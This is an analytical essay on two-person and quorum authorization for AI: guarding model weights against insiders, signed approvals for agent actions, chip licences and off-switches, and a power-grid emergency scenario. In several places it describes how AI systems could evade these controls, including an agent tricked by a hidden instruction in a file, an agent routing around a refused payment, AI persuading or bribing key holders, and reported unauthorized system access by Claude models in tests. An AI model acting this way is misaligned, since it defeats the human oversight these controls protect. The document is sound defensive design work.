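According to Anthropic's May 2025 report, an employee who needs access to its model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic introduced this and more than 100 other controls when it released Claude Opus 4, as part of a set of protections it calls ASL-3. It described two-party authorization as an established practice borrowed from other security-conscious organizations.

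For ASL-3, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but excluded what it calls sophisticated insiders. It defines these as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. So the promise doesn't cover the employees who use the approval system. Requiring a second approver presumably makes theft harder for them too, but Anthropic claims only that it makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

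An outside critic argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If staff at a cloud company can reach the machines that run Claude, Anthropic could class them as sophisticated insiders and exclude them from the promise. But the exclusion would then cover many people Anthropic didn't hire or vet. The critic's reading better fits the plain wording of the promise, though outsiders can't tell how well the cloud companies restrict their own staff.

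Anthropic says that third parties audited an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, and that it hires experts to attack its systems. But these are the company's own accounts of the results, and they are less informative than ICANN's broadcasts and published logs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power since April 2026 to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer may still read a report on security without ever testing whether one person can get at the weights alone.

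In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as the present ones but says the specific tools may change, so it could replace two-party approval with something it considers equally good. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by human or AI insiders. By July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that would protect the weights, among other things. Anthropic sets these goals and decides for itself whether it has met them.

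Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts more weight on supervision. It says that many people have access to a large model's weights because training involves many teams. A dedicated team continuously monitors who has access and how they use it, and looks for ways to reduce that access. This is the company's description of its own practice, and the paper includes no outside verification.

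OpenAI's public statement is older and more general. The company told VentureBeat that it offers outsiders its most capable models only through an online service, so that the weights "remain controlled". That keeps customers from obtaining the weights but doesn't restrict employees' access to them.

Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's level 3. If so, they should be able to resist criminals and most insiders, but not a determined state.

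Lawmakers could require companies to report thefts of model weights without telling them how to approve access. Anthropic (2026) proposed rules in June for large developers that would count the unauthorized removal of weights as a "critical safety incident". Such a rule would give a company a reason to guard its weights but let its engineers choose between a second approver, an isolated network and some other method.

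### Friction and routine approval

Engineers object that a second approver slows everyone down. Even according to OpenBao's proposal, the feature creates complexity and gets in users' way. A worse problem is that people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

Suppose 400 people have access to the weights and each makes five requests a week. At five minutes per request, the approvals would take 167 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time employees. If one of the 100,000 requests in a year of 50 working weeks came from a thief, and 100 colleagues shared the approvals equally, each approver would expect to see a thief's request once in a century. Few people would stay alert for that long, and an approver in a hurry would soon learn that approving requests had never caused trouble. The approver also relies on what the screen displays, as Bybit's signers did.

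The usual response is to reduce the number of people who need access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A simple calculation supports the first view. If one employee in a thousand would help steal the weights, the chance that 400 people include at least two such employees is about 6%. Among 20 people it is about 0.02%. A second approver gives much less protection in a large group because a thief can look for an accomplice. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce official American advice to rotate the approvers, so that a thief can't count on the accomplice being on duty. Having only 20 people would also reduce the number of requests to 100 a week, so approvers could spend an hour on an unusual one.

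Reducing the number of people with direct access to the weights is practical only if everyone else can work without it. RAND argues that most of them can, because few tasks require someone to read or copy the full weights. A researcher can study a model's behaviour by sending it questions, and an engineer can train it further by submitting a job for the company's computers to run. RAND calls these routes permitted interfaces and wants them to be simple, with as little code as possible.

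The draft standard for level 5 goes further and forbids programmers to write and run code interactively in the areas that contain the weights. Programs must pass tests and carry a digital signature before they can run there. People would then approve each program once instead of approving every use of it. They would make far fewer decisions, but each decision would matter more, and they would have to understand the program. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could combine several individually authorized operations to get data out.

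It is uncertain how much work such isolation would take. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, in May 2026 the company postponed a study of isolated networks and doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and was running real workloads in them, mainly to measure the loss of productivity. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, so it seems to have become more optimistic, although it had done less on the physical security these environments would need.

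Anthropic has also reduced friction by having AI do some of the checking. It requires extra reviews of some changes to the code repositories that contain its weights and security systems. Claude helps review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, which leaves people more time for the most important ones. But if a model might try to steal the weights, a person still has to decide which changes count as routine.

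## Signing keys that approve AI actions

Two-person approval for model weights limits what a company's employees can do. Engineers can limit what an AI system does in the same way, by making equipment or an online service require a signature before carrying out certain actions. In tests in 2026, Claude models got into real computer systems without authorization, which gives companies a reason to want such a check.

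### One signature for one action

Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, wants to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,200. It sends the request to a gateway, a separate program that the agent can't alter. The gateway writes out the payee, the amount, an expiry time ten minutes away and a number it has never used before. It shows these details to the company's accountant, whose phone signs them. The gateway then checks the signature, the time and the number, and makes the payment.

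If the agent changes the amount to $42,000, the signature no longer matches. If it keeps the signature for a month, the approval has expired, and if it submits the same approval twice, the gateway detects the repeated number. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a gateway of this kind, which can run only the request it has stored and generates the accountant's display from that request. Bybit's signers lacked this protection, so they signed a different transaction from the one they were shown.

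Agent software already often pauses for approval, but usually without producing a signature that outsiders can check. *Approve What, Exactly?* examined ten programs that run agents and found that none produces an approval record a third party could verify. If an accountant later denies approving a payment, the company's only evidence is its own log.

The agent must also have no other way to make the payment. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent that holds a reusable password for a website where its owner stores code. Someone hides an instruction in a file, and the agent reads it and publishes code where anyone can see it. Anyone who obtains the password can also keep using it. In the paper's design, a separate "custodian" keeps the password. The agent proposes an operation, a person signs a grant for that operation alone, and the custodian carries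 it out and returns only the result. Even a completely deceived agent can then only propose operations. However, the design doesn't cover an attacker who controls the signer's device and could therefore approve any operation.

### From provable contracts to signed approvals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that a precise rule has been met before a drone, a DNA synthesizer or an AI chip can act. The rule might require a signature, a mathematical proof, or both. A proof can be very hard to find but is easy to check (the paper mentions a checker only 300 lines long), so people could let an untrusted AI system find it. Other contracts would control changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the eight zeros on the Minuteman panels as an example of poor security.

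A proof shows only that an action satisfies a written rule. "Pay no more than $5,000 to a supplier on this list" is easy to write as a rule, but "Make no DNA that could harm people" is not, because nobody can yet define every harmful sequence. Requiring a person's signature lets them judge what the rule leaves out, though they may judge badly.

Later proposals apply proofs to software agents. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent attach a short proof that its action meets specified constraints, so that nobody has to rely on the action's source to trust it. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) combine the agent's identity, the exact request, the circumstances and the policy in one authorization that others can check without seeing all the private details.

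Hardware designers have concentrated on the chips that run AI. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could block a very large training run unless the owner had a signed, unexpired licence for it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops.

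In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small checking circuits into the chip itself. Each circuit generates a random number, waits for a signature on that number, and then lets its part of the chip run for a limited time. An old signature can't be reused because the number is new each time. The main design stores only the public half of the signing key, so a thief who takes the chip apart can't find the private half. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100, a widely used AI chip.

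The public number is wired into the circuit, which makes it hard to tamper with but also impossible to replace if someone steals the signing key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a theft, as group codes do for nuclear weapons. Designers could also wire in a spare number.

For software agents, *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a "mandate" that a person signs in advance. It lists what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval, and when the mandate expires. Each action carries a mark showing that it falls within the mandate, and a second mark if a person approved that particular action. After an accident, an investigator could tell whether anyone had looked at the action beforehand.

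Two further designs deal mainly with keeping records. *HDP* (2026) records what a person authorized as one agent passes work to another. Toraman (2026), in *The NOA Action Digest*, defines a number that links an approval to later events, such as a payment. Most of this work is at an early stage:

| Design | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Provable contracts | A proposal that depends on some technology that doesn't exist yet |
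| Sealed chips with signed licences | A proposal, though some chips already have related security features |
| Off-switch circuits | A design on paper |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's authorization | A proof of concept |
| SUDP | Working reference software, which needs special hardware to meet one of its seven security aims |
| HDP | A first version that records approvals but doesn't enforce them |
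| NOA Action Digest | An individual's draft with reference software, not an agreed standard |

In Toraman's draft, the approval record names the person who approved but is signed with the gateway's key. Toraman warns that the signature therefore proves that the gateway issued the record, but not that the named person held a key or approved anything. The same warning applies to many approval systems. Matching codes, for example, don't prove to a missile crew that a particular person approved the launch order.

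### Who should hold the key

For an invoice or an email, the obvious holder of the signing key is the person or company that the agent works for. Choosing a holder is harder when an action could harm other people, or when one key could control many chips.

The developer of an AI system knows it best. Its engineers can notice a strange request because they have seen thousands of ordinary ones, they can be on call all night, and they can replace a stolen key without negotiating with anyone. But the developer usually earns money when its system is working, so it has a reason to approve too much. A model that tried to escape its controls would probably also be running on the developer's computers, close to the people and machines that held the key.

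Governments have decades of experience in guarding codes, and courts and voters can hold them to account. A government might also know about threats it can't disclose to a company. Licences could be useful for exported chips, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. However, governments also use AI. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organization Forethought, warns that a commander could use military AI systems to seize control of a country. Requiring a signature won't stop that commander if the army approves its own AI actions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a government could abuse the power to license each chip separately by switching off particular users' chips.

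A quorum of separate bodies is the usual answer to both problems. Petrie recommends one so that a thief can't issue licences after stealing a single key. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a large training run might need signatures from a majority of a group of governments, or from all of them, so that rival countries could hold back together. Among smaller systems, HDP's next version is meant to let several people approve an action at once, rather than in sequence as they do now. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) considers requiring several supervisors to approve a robot's riskier actions.

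*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines what could go wrong when governments share control of the rules on chips. In its basic plan, every government in the group must sign any change to the rules, and each set of rules expires after about three months. If the governments couldn't agree on new rules, all the chips would lock. One government could then demand concessions for its signature, and it would be in a very strong position if it had secretly found a way to bypass the lock on its own chips. The plan therefore lets a majority extend the existing rules. A simple voting system would avoid the veto, but powerful countries might not accept it. If a change needs seven of ten votes, a country must hold four votes to block it alone.

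Requiring unanimity lets any one member block a proposal. This makes a group more cautious when it votes on actions, because the member most worried about the risk can stop them, but less cautious when it votes on new restrictions, because the least worried member can stop those. A group that wants to be cautious should therefore make restrictions easy to add and dangerous actions hard to approve.

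A quorum also needs some way to show that it has not signed any secret licences. This is much harder than proving that a licence exists, which anyone can do by displaying it. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. ICANN addresses it by using its key only in public, but that would not suit every government.

The case for giving nobody the key comes from the chip industry. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in 2025, argues that a remote off-switch in a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while preserving government access. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and people lost confidence in the security of systems that used it. NVIDIA accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and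 controls them. It compares a chip with a built-in off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Its argument is still strong against a secret switch with one key, since anyone who stole that key could disable hospitals and factories around the world. It is weaker against the plan by Petrie and colleagues, who want an open design that anyone can inspect and would let several governments share control. Even then, a chip's owner would have to accept a lock that others controlled, and an undiscovered flaw could affect every chip with the same design.

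On these arguments, a quorum is the best choice for a rare action that could hurt many people and can wait a few minutes, but a poor choice for paying invoices. For a chip in a hospital scanner, NVIDIA is probably right that nobody outside the hospital should have a key.

### An emergency on a power grid

Suppose an AI system helps run a city's power grid. It makes small adjustments by itself, but it needs signatures from three of seven people to disconnect a whole district. Two are engineers at the grid company. The other five come one each from the regulator, the fire service, the hospitals, the city government and a neighbouring grid company, so no organization can approve a disconnection alone.

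One night during a storm, the system predicts that a power line will overload in 40 minutes and proposes to disconnect District 4 for half an hour. Each holder sees the request on a screen that doesn't rely on the AI system's software, along with a reading from the line's own meter. Three of them approve, their devices produce a threshold signature, and the switches check it and open. (Automatic relays would have to deal with any fault that needed a response within seconds, because nobody could sign in time.)

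In the earlier example of a three-of-seven rule, where each holder is unavailable 30% of the time, the group fails to produce a signature about 3% of the time. At three in the morning, each holder might have only a 50% chance of answering within 20 minutes. The chance that fewer than three answer would then be 23%, so the city also needs an emergency release.

The simplest one is a set of narrow grants that the seven sign in advance. In October they could sign five grants for the winter, each letting the switches disconnect one named district, once, for up to 30 minutes. The switches would accept a grant only if the line's meter showed a dangerous load, and only until 31 March. An intruder who could falsify the meter readings might black out five districts for half an hour each. That would be serious, but the signers would have known the limit when they signed. A grant to disconnect "any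 district, when necessary" would set almost no limit. *AuthGuard-R* similarly recommends that approval for a high-risk robot action be tied to one robot, one version of its mission, a set range of actions and an expiry time.

A second group could cover unforeseen emergencies. For example, any two of five engineers at a backup control centre could approve a disconnection if the first group hasn't answered within 15 minutes. If each engineer is available 70% of the time, the second group would fail about 3% of the time. Both groups would fail together less than 1% of the time, provided the storm didn't cut off both.

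The second group also makes misuse easier. If each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two of the five engineers are corrupt is about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 29,000 for at least three of the original seven. An attacker would therefore try to recruit two engineers and then jam the first group's phones. To limit the damage, the city could let the second group disconnect only one district at a time, and let any member of the first group cancel the second group's decision.

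Every emergency approval should end automatically. In this example, the switches close again after half an hour unless three of the original seven sign an extension. Engineers have to decide beforehand whether closing them is safe, because reconnecting a district to a damaged line might cause a larger failure. Expiry also depends on a reliable clock. An intruder who set the switches' clock back could revive an old approval, so each approval needs a number that works only once.

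The next morning, the company has to work out which shares may have leaked during the emergency, for example because a holder signed from a borrowed laptop. If only one or two could have leaked, issuing new shares is enough, but if three could have, the company needs a new key. Replacing the old key is much quicker if every switch already has a spare public number and the shares of the matching signing key are still in their safes. Once the switches stop accepting the old key, the unused winter grants stop working too, so the group has to sign new ones.

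### Stopping is different from permitting

A false order to stop can do much less harm than a false permission. If somebody wrongly halts a model's training, the company loses some computing time. One person can therefore safely hold a key that halts training, and the company could even give one to each of seven people. If each had a 1% chance of misusing it in any year, somebody would misuse a key in about 7% of years, and the company might lose an afternoon's work each time. Restarting should still need three signatures. Otherwise a stopped AI system would need to persuade only one person to let it continue.

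Elsewhere, stopping an AI system can kill people. NVIDIA lists medical scanners, air traffic radar and city traffic management systems among the uses for its chips. Anyone with a single key that stopped all of them could cause a disaster. On the power grid, stopping the AI system should leave the switches as they are and hand control to the staff, who would need regular practice at running the grid without it.

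A stop order also has to reach the chip, and Petrie and colleagues point out that the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block the order. They conclude that the only reliable remote stop is a licence that runs out unless someone renews it. But then a broken network or a lost signing key also stops the chip. Their remedies include licences that last for days, backup copies of the key in different places, and other ways to deliver a licence, such as by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device. Longer licences make accidental stops less likely but deliberate ones slower, so a dangerous system with a seven-day licence might run for another week.

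Petrie and colleagues also discuss a fallback that would always allow small computations, and others known to be safe, even without a licence. A hospital could then keep using an approved program during a dispute over licences. But users could refuse to update the fallback rules, so the designers might never be able to close a loophole in them.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear release would be rare, but AI agents may need approvals all day. Suppose a company has 500 agents, each of which makes 20 requests a day that need a signature. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours a day, the work of about ten people. If mandates covered 99% of the requests, 100 a day would be left, and one person could spend five minutes on each. Nobody would look at the other 9,900 before the agents acted, so the company would depend on whoever wrote the mandates having anticipated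 the dangerous cases.

Faster computers would not speed up approvals much. SUDP's software adds less than a thousandth of a second to each operation, and *AuthGuard-R* notes that most of the delay may come from waiting for supervisors to reply.

The signer also has a harder job than a missile crew, which only has to compare two codes. The signer has to decide whether an AI system's action is a good idea. If the action is to install 3,000 lines of new code, the signer may be unable to tell. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, where the chip can't detect whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. A human signer might not be able to tell either, but could insist on a trial in a simulation or approve a smaller step that is easy to reverse.

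Nuclear engineers can put a lock inside the weapon, where it is hard to bypass, but an AI system may have several routes to the same result. If the gateway refuses a payment, the agent might find another password or ask an employee to make the payment. Chip licensing has the same problem on a larger scale, because Petrie and colleagues accept that some chips will always remain outside any licensing system. They expect their enclosures to govern only the AI work that needs the most computing power.

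Unlike a warhead, an AI system can also argue for its own release. Tegmark and Omohundro predict that advanced AI systems will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and that small groups with great power will be natural targets. They report no experiment on people who hold keys. If they are right, dividing the key among several people helps more against bribery than against persuasion, because the system would have to bribe each holder separately but could use one argument on all of them.

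Suppose that three of seven holders must sign to approve an action, and that an AI system arguing for a harmful one has a 10% chance of convincing each holder, independently of the others. It would have a 2.6% chance of getting three signatures on a single attempt, but a 93% chance of succeeding at least once if it made a fresh attempt every day for 100 days. The holders should therefore see every earlier refusal, and after each one the system should have to wait or produce new evidence that people can check without its help.

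Tegmark and Omohundro would rather take the decision away from people and require a proof, which argument cannot change. People would still have to write the rules and vote on changes to them. A persuasive AI system could try to influence those votes, but they would be much rarer than requests for approval, and the voters could take weeks to think about each one.
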